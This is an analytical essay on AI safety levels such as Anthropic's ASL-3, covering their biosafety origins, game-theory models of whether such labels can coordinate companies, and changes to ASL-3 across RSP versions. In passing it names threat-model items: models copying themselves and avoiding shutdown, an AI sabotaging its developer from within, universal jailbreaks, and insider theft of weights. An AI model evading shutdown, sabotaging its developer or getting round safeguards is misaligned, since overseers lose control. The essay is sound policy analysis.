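# Named AI safety levels as a shared vocabulary for developers, regulators and the public

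## Where numbered AI safety levels come from and how they work

An AI safety level is a short name that an AI company uses to sum up how dangerous a model may be and how strictly the company must guard it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has "ASL-3", and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has "High" and "Critical". These names come from safety frameworks, which are published policies on how companies test their most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. A framework can run to twenty pages or more of definitions and procedures. Most people will only ever see the label, in a headline or a product announcement, so it matters how much they can learn from it. The labels could be a shared vocabulary for developers, regulators and the public, or they could be mostly branding.

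### If-then commitments

More computing power improves AI models overall at a fairly predictable pace, but it is hard to predict when a particular skill will appear, so nobody can say in advance which dangerous skills the next model will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, compared this to a car industry in which each new car model might suddenly gain a new power, such as a rocket boost. A company can respond with what people in the field call an if-then commitment, a promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a given capability. This lets the company avoid applying every precaution now, which wouldn't be sensible, without waiting for an accident before it acts.

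Biological weapons are the usual example. The company starts by describing an ability that would worry it, such as giving a would-be bioweapon maker substantially more help than search engines and textbooks do. That description is the capability threshold. The company then runs evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has the ability. If it does, or if the company can no longer show that it doesn't, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Some safeguards protect against misuse, such as classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers for weapons content and block it. Others protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without any classifier.

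A threshold of this kind concerns the abilities a model has, even if it has been trained not to use them. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with access to the weights can usually undo this training cheaply. Anthropic (2023) therefore counted any ability that a person could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model that refuses every question about pathogens can still meet the threshold. A high level doesn't mean that the product on sale will help anyone build a weapon, because its safeguards may prevent that.

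### What ASL-1 to ASL-4 first meant

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. The company took the general idea from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and was the first major AI company to adopt such a policy. The RSP covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models and precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

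The lowest level, ASL-1, was for systems that obviously pose no such risk, and it required no safeguards. Anthropic's examples were a language model from 2018 and a program that only plays chess.

ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might offer information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level and thought the other leading models of the time probably belonged there too. Most of the safeguards were measures Anthropic had already adopted or promised, like training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves.

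A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. To test for the second condition, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert between two and eight hours. One task was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads by itself between poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

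The ASL-3 safeguards were much more demanding. Criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to get the model's weights, and even a state should have to spend heavily to steal them. World-class experts would also have to attack the finished product for many hours, a practice called red-teaming, without getting seriously dangerous help from it. Amodei told the summit that meeting the red-teaming condition would take research breakthroughs.

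Anthropic presented its early description of ASL-4 as a guess. At that level, AI might have become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model might be able to replicate itself in the real world and avoid shutdown unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or its weights might give a malicious AI program a massive boost. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 properly before it trained any ASL-3 model, and warned that the final version would probably differ greatly from these early guesses.

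Because a model can gain abilities partway through training, Anthropic committed to run evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It intended the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from dangerous abilities. If a model triggered that warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

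A model could therefore trigger the ASL-3 tests, and get ASL-3 safeguards, while still falling short of the ability the level was meant to mark. It is hard to say how far short. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) conceded on its page of policy updates that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence anyway. In that domain, the sixfold figure was closer to a rough judgment than an engineering calculation.

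### The microbe and the laboratory

Anthropic modeled its levels "loosely" on biosafety levels, the scale that American laboratories use for work with dangerous biological materials. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published with the National Institutes of Health, defines four levels. According to *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, part of the US health department, people in a BSL-1 laboratory need no special equipment and study agents that don't consistently make healthy adults ill. In a BSL-4 laboratory, they study agents that cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or therapy exists, and they work in an isolated zone, using air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, as ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*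 (2021) explains, and Anthropic structured its safeguards the same way.

A biosafety level, though, describes the laboratory. Microbes are classified separately into risk groups, also numbered from 1 to 4. Virginia Tech's guide for its researchers, *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels*, warns that the biosafety level an experiment needs depends on what they plan to do with the organism as well as on its risk group. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) gives tuberculosis as an example. Handling the bacterium in sealed cultures is far less dangerous than treating concentrated pellets of it with ultrasound, even though its risk group is the same in both cases.

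People confuse the two scales even though they have different names. In a draft of its current laboratory manual, WHO blamed its own earlier editions for "the misconception" that a microbe's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. The final version, *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), replaces the numbered levels with chapters on "core requirements", "heightened control measures" and "maximum containment measures". When it released the manual, WHO (2021) noted that during COVID-19 some people were doing rapid tests outside laboratories while others isolated the same virus under much stricter containment.

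Anthropic used one number for both a set of safety measures and the models that required them, and the text of its first RSP supports either reading. A footnote said that "ASL-N" was primarily a name for a set of safety measures, as BSL-N is, but that it was "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-N if its capabilities merited those measures. The main text on the same page began by defining ASL-2 "as models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe". Amodei also told the summit that ASL-1 "represents models with little to no risk". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, instead describes ASLs as the first version's name for the required mitigations.

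Whether an ASL number refers to a model's capability or its safeguards probably matters little as long as the two move together, because the number is the same either way. The distinction matters when a company applies stricter safeguards to a model as a precaution, without having shown that the model is dangerous. "This is an ASL-3 model" could then mean that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or only that the company guards it as if it had. A microbiologist could say "risk group 2, handled at BSL-3" and be understood, but Anthropic's 2023 vocabulary had no equally short way to say this. In October 2024, Anthropic clarified the definition in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which describes the levels as standards made up of "technical and operational measures". It had revised the policy six more times by May 2026.

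The comparison is loose in other ways, some of which Anthropic acknowledged. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 system, so Anthropic described its scheme as "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic also made a model's level depend on the state of the world. A model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological attack improved or the dangerous information became widely available, although a rival's release of an equally dangerous model would not count as a reason to lower the level.

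Public agencies write the American biosafety levels, which many laboratories use, whereas Anthropic wrote its own scale and then decided where its own models stood on it. This seems to be the most important difference for a shared vocabulary, though Anthropic didn't dwell on it.

### What Anthropic hoped public thresholds would do

In the post that introduced version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) explained why it had published the levels instead of keeping them internal. It had wanted the RSP to motivate its own staff, since a team that can't launch a model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to build them. Amodei had made the same point in 2023, saying that missing an RSP deadline was meant to affect whether the company could keep training models and ship products on time, and that several teams had to hire much faster as a result.

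Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Policies like the RSP might then become industry standards or influence laws. Amodei called them a prototype for regulation, though he didn't want governments to copy Anthropic's text word for word.

Anthropic's most ambitious hope was that thresholds would build agreement about risk. If a model became able to support making a bioweapon from start to finish, Anthropic would put its own safeguards in place, then take its evidence to other companies and governments and argue that they should act too. It expected to need their help because some of the later safeguards, like stopping misuse by states, were probably beyond any single company.

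By Anthropic's own account, the results were mixed. It says that the need to meet ASL-3 drove its work on classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. The hope for agreement mostly failed because models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, and a company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to convince others. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, though it had no obvious reason to invent the failure. The claim about the other companies deserves more caution. The timing fits, but ARC Evals had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies before Anthropic published one, so Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause.

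In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had followed Anthropic with similar frameworks. Most of them didn't adopt the numbering and use different names, such as OpenAI's High and Critical or Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

Labels like these might be useful in four ways. Someone who reads "ASL-3" could know where a model stands without going through the evaluation results. People could use the labels to compare one company's model with another's. Legislators could write a duty that applies from a certain level upward. And a label could promote the company, because a name that recalls laboratory containment sounds rigorous. Only the promotional use would still work if nobody outside the company could say what the label means.

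## When a label can coordinate people who do not trust each other

Companies could also use a shared label to act together. A company that tightens its safeguards alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, but several companies might be willing to tighten theirs at the same time if they could agree on when. Anthropic hoped its thresholds would mark such moments for governments as well as companies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps determine when a label could coordinate them in this way.

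### Focal points

The idea comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without talking if one option stands out and each expects the others to notice it. He called this option a focal point, and wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, retell his example of two army commanders who would both rather stop advancing than fight. If there is a river between them, each can expect the other to stop there, so both may stop even if this leaves one side with more land.

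An AI safety level might work the same way. AI models improve more or less gradually, so there is no obvious moment to add expensive safeguards, but a named level could mark one.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to tighten their safeguards now or wait. The payoffs in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's are listed first.

| | B tightens | B waits |
|---|---|---|
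| A tightens | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies tighten their safeguards, neither loses customers to the other, and an accident that would hurt the whole industry becomes less likely. If only one does, it pays for the safeguards and loses customers.

Once both companies have tightened, neither wants to back out, because its payoff would drop from 4 to 3. But if both are waiting, neither wants to tighten first, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing course alone, and this game has two. Both companies prefer the one in which both tighten, but they could easily get stuck waiting.

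A's decision depends on how likely it thinks B is to tighten. If that probability is p, A can expect 4p from tightening and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from waiting. Tightening is better only if p is more than two-thirds.

A public label can raise p. Suppose both companies have said that they will tighten when any company's model reaches "Level 3", and then one of them announces that its model has. Each knows that the other has seen the announcement. They don't need to trust each other's intentions, since each does better by tightening if it expects the other to tighten. Private evidence of the same danger would be less useful, because A couldn't be sure that B had seen it or would act on it.

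This only works if both companies would stick with tightening once both had done it. If a company that waits while its rival tightens gets 5 in the table instead of 3, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a label can't change that. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need something like a law or an enforceable agreement to escape it. It isn't obvious which version is closer to the real AI industry. That probably depends on how many customers a cautious company would lose and how much its rivals fear an accident that would hurt them all.

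### When the players want different things

Even companies that want to tighten safeguards together may disagree about when. A company that already has good classifiers loses little by tightening early, whereas a rival that still has to build them would prefer a later date. Each might accept the other's date rather than move alone. Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different places.

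Schelling thought that focal points would still work when they gave one player a smaller share. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues explain in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019) that he expected rational players to "discipline" themselves to accept the smaller share if coordination was valuable enough.

In 2008, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported experiments in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that cast doubt on whether a familiar label is enough to coordinate people whose interests differ. In one experiment, whose instructions appear in the paper's web appendix, people imagined playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player chose the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building, and both would get $100 if they chose the same building and nothing otherwise. Of 60 people, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two players picked at random would match 82%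 of the time. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that matching at one building would give one player $101 and the other $100, and matching at the other building would reverse those amounts. Only 60% of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower, which implies that two players would match only about half the time.

The researchers also ran a version with real money in a class. Each person played anonymously with a classmate and circled X or Y. If the two matched, each got $5. X stood out enough for 76% to choose it, which gives a 64% chance of a match. In other versions, one player got a bonus if both chose X and the other got the same bonus if both chose Y. A bonus of just 10 cents cut the chance of a match to 38%, below the 50% that players would get by flipping coins.

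People can coordinate less often than they would by flipping coins if the two sides lean toward different options. With a bonus of $1 or $5, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. With a bonus of 10 cents, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the others did, so each side tended to give way and they still failed to match.

The finding held up when *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated the X-Y games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. This table shows how often two players, or two teams in the German experiment, could expect to match. Payoffs are in dollars for the American experiment and in units worth 0.40 euros for the German one.

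| Payoffs if the players match | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

The German students played in teams of two, and each wrote a message to persuade their teammate, so the researchers could read the reasoning behind the choices. When the payoffs were equal, 48 of the 56 messages that might have involved thinking about what the other team would do started from the idea that X stood out. With the smallest difference in payoffs, only 9 of 92 such messages did, while 70 assumed that people are drawn to whatever pays them more. One student suggested taking the better-paid option because the other team would surely give in over four cents, although the other team could reason the same way.

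These results are evidence against the idea that a label alone could coordinate AI companies. The companies' costs of tightening on a given date surely differ by more than the 2% that was enough to confuse students. But the students played once, for small sums and without talking to the other side. Larger sums probably wouldn't have helped much, since tripling the stakes in a later experiment by Isoni and colleagues didn't make players follow the label more when their interests conflicted. Isoni and colleagues also report that pairs of people chose the focal option more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging because companies make decisions in groups.

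Whether a conflict of interest destroys a focal point at once also depends on how the game is set up. In another set of experiments they describe, two players each claimed discs worth money on a board, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. The obvious rule was for each player to take the nearer disc. When the discs were equally valuable, giving each player a nearer disc raised their expected earnings from 47% to 84% of the money available. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, it raised earnings from 49% to 65%. The benefit was smaller at 8 and 3, and had practically disappeared at 10 and 1.

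Real companies don't know exactly what tightening would cost their rivals. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues used a similar board to test whether people who can't see a conflict are more likely to follow the label. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who could see the conflict, and possibly worse. When neither player knew the exact payoffs, the label helped more, but still less than when there was no conflict.

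Unequal payoffs harm coordination less than disagreement about which outcome to choose. Isoni and colleagues describe a "pizza night game", in which a couple have to meet at one of two pizza places. The wife likes pizza more than her husband does, so she gains more wherever they meet, but neither of them prefers one place to the other. Players coordinated better in this game than in the Battle of the Sexes, where each player prefers a different outcome, even when one got 17 and the other 4. If the same is true of companies, a safety level could help them coordinate even if it costs a small company more than a large one, as long as they don't want to tighten their safeguards at different times.

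In a 1993 experiment, two players could earn 600 and 200 points if they coordinated, but each wanted the 600. Without communication, they reached one particular player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. When that player could send a nonbinding message about what he or she planned to do, they reached it 96% of the time. This suggests that a company could coordinate others by announcing its plans first. However, when players in the disc games could exchange offers for 90 seconds, they mostly looked for deals that claimed all the money and split it as equally as possible. Labels mainly affected who got the larger share.

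A public authority could also supply the focal point. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* reports two experiments in which legal rules did this, including one in which a default rule guided people negotiating a contract. However, in the theoretical model of Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), a player who strongly dislikes inequality can rationally ignore a third party's recommendation that would leave the player far behind, if ignoring it doesn't reduce the player's own payoff too much.

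### Labels as messages from an interested party

The player who announced a plan in the 1993 experiment had little reason to lie, because once the other player believed the message, the announcer did best by following the plan. An AI company that announces a level is describing its own model, which outsiders can't easily examine, and the company has a stake in how they react.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that a sender with a stake in the outcome who communicates this way will, in effect, report only which range the truth lies in. A label such as "Level 3" is a message of this kind.

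In the simplest version of their model, applied to an AI company, the danger of the company's AI model is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows m and announces a label. Outsiders then decide how strictly to respond, on the same scale, and they want their response to equal m. The company wants a somewhat milder response, m − b, where b measures the conflict of interest. It doesn't want the mildest possible response, perhaps because a serious accident would hurt it too. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants.

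If outsiders took exact figures at face value, the company would understate the danger by some amount. Outsiders would learn to add that amount back, and the company would then understate the danger even more, so they couldn't believe any exact figure. Broad levels can remain believable because the company would have to understate the danger by a whole level, and the response might then be milder than even the company wants.

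To find how wide the levels must be, suppose a company's model is exactly on the border between two of them, at a. The level below has width u and the level above has width v. Outsiders who believe a label will respond with the midpoint of its range, so the two possible responses are a − u/2 and a + v/2. The company must be indifferent between them, because otherwise companies on one side of the border would choose the wrong label. Its preferred response, a − b, must therefore be halfway between the two. This means that u − v = 4b, so each level must be 4b wider than the one above it.

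If there are N levels and the top one has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. That total must equal 1, the length of the scale, and w must be more than zero. Outsiders can therefore believe N different labels only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Suppose b = 0.05, so that the company wants a response milder by a twentieth of the scale. The left side is 0.6 for three levels and 1.2 for four, so at most three levels are possible. If b = 0.1, it is 0.4 for two levels and 1.2 for three, so at most two are possible. If b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two levels, which is too high. The company can then only give every model the same label, and outsiders learn nothing from it.

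The company could still publish a scale with ten levels, but outsiders would have no reason to believe the finer distinctions. The most reassuring label is also the vaguest. When b = 0.05, the lowest of the three levels covers everything from 0 to about 0.53, and when b = 0.1, the lower of the two covers everything from 0 to 0.7. These numbers of levels are maximums, because outsiders can always ignore the labels completely, and then the company has no reason to choose them carefully.

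This application to AI labels is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured b for an AI company and a model's dangers don't fit on a single scale. A company might also want to exaggerate the danger, either to seem responsible or to make its product sound powerful. If outsiders know it has this bias, the maximum number of levels stays the same, but the top level becomes the broadest.

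Audits and penalties loosen the limit because a company can then expect to lose something by using a false label. Take the case where b = 0.25 and cheap talk conveys nothing. Suppose "low" and "high" labels split the scale at 0.5, and outsiders who believe them respond with 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. A company whose model is just above 0.5 would like a response of about 0.25. Its loss is about (0.75 − 0.25)², or 0.25, if it uses the honest label, and almost zero if it uses the false one. If the expected penalty for lying is more than 0.25, the company will use the honest label, and so will companies with more dangerous models, because they have less to gain from lying. If auditors catch only half of all false labels, the penalty has to be more than 0.5.

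Audits could also make lying practically impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. In that case, the company with the safest model has a reason to prove it. Its disclosure makes the remaining companies look worse, so the next safest has a reason to do the same, and eventually outsiders assume the worst about any company that stays quiet. This only works if outsiders know that the company has test results to show.

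Companies often publish a label together with a longer report, which may be harder to falsify. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies a similar mixture, in which one message is free and misreporting in the other has a cost. As that cost shrinks, the model approaches ordinary cheap talk, so a token fine for a misleading report probably wouldn't add much. A visible sacrifice can also make a message more believable. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that people can sometimes communicate more if they can give up money in public. A company that delays a profitable launch to finish its safeguards makes a similar sacrifice, although outsiders may wonder whether the delay had another cause.

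### Five conditions for a useful label

The coordination game and the cheap-talk model suggest five conditions a label should meet for outsiders to rely on it. These conditions come from simple models and laboratory games, so a label that fails one might still be of some use.

1. The label should have one referent. Otherwise people may react to different things while using the same word, as they could with the two readings of "ASL-3".

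2. Its meaning should be stable. Schelling counted precedent among the cues that people use to coordinate, but a precedent only helps if the word means the same thing the next time. If a company rewrites the definition, people who learned the old one may act at the wrong moment.

3. The trigger should be publicly visible. In the two-company game, the label works because each company knows that the other has seen it too. A decision that a company makes internally, on evidence that others can't see, gives its rivals much less to go on.

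4. Someone outside the company should check the label. Otherwise, outsiders can only believe as many levels as the company's conflict of interest allows, and they may not know how large that conflict is.

5. The label should have the same consequence for every company that uses it. If "High" means a delayed launch at one company and some extra paperwork at another, the two will want to declare it at different times, which is the kind of conflict that made labels fail in the experiments. A regulator who treated the two declarations alike would also be treating very different precautions as equal.

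## How the meaning of ASL-3 changed while its name stayed

ASL-3 is a good test of the first two conditions, a single referent and a stable meaning. Anthropic published four versions of its RSP between September 2023 and May 2025 and used the name in all of them. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By then, many details of what ASL-3 meant had changed since the first version.

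This table compares the four versions. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 (October 2024) | 2.1 (March 2025) | 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ASL-3 refers to | Mainly safeguards, but also the models that need them | Safeguards only, split into a deployment standard and a security standard | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| What triggers it | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or passing half of a set of autonomy tasks | Helping people with basic technical training get and use CBRN weapons; automating or greatly speeding up AI research (at least the security standard) | The same weapons threshold; replacing an entry-level researcher (security standard only) | As in 2.1 |
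| Misuse safeguards | World-class experts attack the product for dozens of hours per topic and get no seriously dangerous help | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get such help consistently; no set number of hours | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| Security | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can't without significant expense | Strong protection against most attackers | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0, with fewer insiders covered |
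| Attackers excluded | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Those groups, states that specifically target Anthropic, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | As in 2.0 | Also all other insiders working for a state, and any insider who has or can request access to systems that process the weights |

### A name for the safeguards alone

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic stopped using ASL numbers for models but kept them for safeguards. It introduced capability thresholds as a separate term for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must strengthen its protections, and the ASL specifies what those protections must be. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it could now match safeguards to specific abilities instead of "broad model categories".

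This change let Anthropic say that a model had ASL-3 safeguards without implying that the model was dangerous. The company could also apply one ASL-3 standard without the other. An AI that could automate AI research would be worth stealing, but it wouldn't necessarily need classifiers that look for questions about weapons. Version 2.0 therefore required at least the ASL-3 security standard for such a model, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

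However, people could now learn less from "ASL-3" alone. It could mean both standards or only one, and it didn't identify the ability that had made them necessary. It also no longer implied that a model had done well on a particular test. Under version 1.0, Anthropic specified its tests in advance, and a model that passed them triggered the next level. From version 2.0 on, the company had to make a convincing case that a model was still well below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic warned that there might be "a substantial period" when it couldn't rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though its models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold.

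Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks, or might trigger long before a model was dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one.

The old tests were also less precise than they looked. A model reached ASL-3 for autonomy by passing half of a set of expert-level tasks, five of which Anthropic had listed as examples. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary published when version 2.0 came out, an outside observer accused the company of later treating this threshold as a mere early warning. The observer withdrew the accusation after another reader concluded from the wording that the threshold was half of all tasks of this kind, and that the five examples were only a sample.

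If that reading is right, five tasks were too few. Suppose a model can pass 60% of such tasks, clearly over the threshold. If its results on the tasks are independent, it will still pass two or fewer of the five about 32% of the time, and Anthropic would then miss an ASL-3 model. Anthropic made the test more cautious by counting one success in ten tries as a pass, but it isn't clear that this was enough.

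### Which abilities call for ASL-3

Suppose a model could pass most of the autonomy tasks, such as writing a simple worm, but couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Under version 1.0, it would have been ASL-3. Under version 2.0, passing these tasks became a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but didn't require ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen these tasks as a trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at this level needed ASL-3 safeguards.

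Version 1.0 treated cyberattacks, along with CBRN weapons, as a form of catastrophic misuse that could make a model ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic moved cyber abilities to a list of those that needed further investigation, with no threshold or fixed safeguards. Its stated reason was that such abilities might also help defenders.

The weapons threshold became more specific. In version 1.0, the test was whether a model substantially increased the risk of misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Version 2.0 specified the users to consider, who have something like an undergraduate science degree, enough money and up to a year to work, but no specialized expertise. It compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Fixing the year made this part of ASL-3 more stable, since the baseline in version 1.0 could rise as dangerous information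 became more widely available.

A member of the nonprofit SaferAI claimed that version 2.0 was weaker and vaguer overall. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* partly agreed. It said that the threshold for autonomy and AI research was much higher than before and the misuse safeguards were somewhat weaker, but that the weapons threshold was not clearly weaker and the old policy had been vague too.

Anthropic revised the thresholds again in version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025. It renamed the weapons threshold CBRN-3 and added CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. Anthropic provisionally defined that level of help as bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. It also split the research-automation threshold in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it could take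 over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and AI R&D-5 if it could speed up AI progress dramatically.

The AI R&D-5 threshold is demanding. A model meets it if two years of growth in effective compute, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, happen in one year. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training. Two years of such growth is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

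A calculation in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests that the model has to do more than make researchers twice as productive. If computing power keeps growing at its usual 4.2-fold a year, everything else has to grow by 35² ÷ 4.2, or about 290-fold. In a normal year it grows by 2.8 × 3, or 8.4-fold. Since 8.4 raised to the power of 2.67 is about 290, the other kinds of progress have to go about 2.7 times as fast. The difference matters for the label because version 2.0 required at least ASL-3 security at this point, while version 2.1 required at least ASL-4.

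The numbers in the new names also don't always match the ASL numbers, which can mislead readers. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. But AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 security. Someone who hears that a model has reached "level 4" for AI research could easily, and wrongly, assume that it needs ASL-4 safeguards.

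### What the safeguards have to achieve

The wording of the misuse safeguards changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0. In version 1.0, Anthropic expected expert red-teaming to take "at least many dozens of hours" per topic, and it would keep records of people's prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 required evidence that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but did not specify the number of red-teaming hours or the criteria for passing. It also required Anthropic to build several layers of defense, fix weaknesses quickly and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working.

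The security requirements also became less detailed. In version 1.0, Anthropic included a page of specific measures, such as giving employees access to the weights only through managed interfaces, and promised a fuller list once the research institute RAND had published a report on protecting model weights. The report came out in May 2024, but *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the list hadn't appeared by October. That month, Anthropic did publish a detailed plan for its ASL-3 safeguards on its policy updates page, including fake model weights to catch thieves and a rule that several people must approve access to the real ones. It called the plan non-binding, so it hadn't committed to these measures.

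The outside observer first objected that Anthropic was describing security themes instead of making a real if-then commitment. A policy this vague wouldn't guarantee much if a less careful company adopted it. Another commenter replied that version 2.0 was clearer about the most important point, whom the company had to keep out. The observer then came to think that a company shouldn't commit early to specific measures, because it can't know which will turn out best. But a strong version of this more general approach would need outside auditors, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the company met the ASL-3 standard.

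Anthropic also gave itself more ways to proceed if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 1.0 called for a pause in training. Version 2.0 let the two executives approve temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network, that were quicker to set up and gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic still promised not to train an equally or more capable model until it had met the ASL-3 security standard.

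In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act. In version 1.0, Anthropic had wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" and had imagined loosening its policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state bringing the world close to catastrophe. The footnote weakens the label as a way to coordinate, because if every company had such a clause, one careless company could release all the others from their commitments.

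### The insiders in the footnote

Version 1.0 aimed to make stealing the model expensive even for states. Version 2.0 no longer covered states that specifically targeted Anthropic, because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. Anthropic still promised to defend against state programs that attacked many companies at once with ordinary techniques. The changelog described the change as having "clarified" which attackers were covered, although it reduced the protection promised against states.

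Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 included employees among the possible thieves, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 still included employees in its main text, but its rewritten footnote excluded every insider who was either sophisticated or working for a state.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Any other employee is a "basic" insider. ASL-3 security therefore still had to stop an employee who would need to break in to reach the weights, but not one whose job already provided a way to reach them.

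In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the excluded insiders didn't matter much for the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For the weapons threshold, the danger is that many people get to use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Only a fairly small number of employees could steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, the main danger is that an AI system sabotages the company from within, which it can do without being stolen.

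The argument about weapons is incomplete because having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage from one. An employee who copied the weights and posted them online would immediately give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think such a leak was very unlikely, but it didn't give them in the changelog.

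The timing also looks bad. Anthropic may have changed the footnote because it was about to need ASL-3 and couldn't meet the older wording. It may also have looked at the standard more closely as it prepared to apply it for the first time, and found parts it now thought were wrong. The policy texts don't settle why it made the change.

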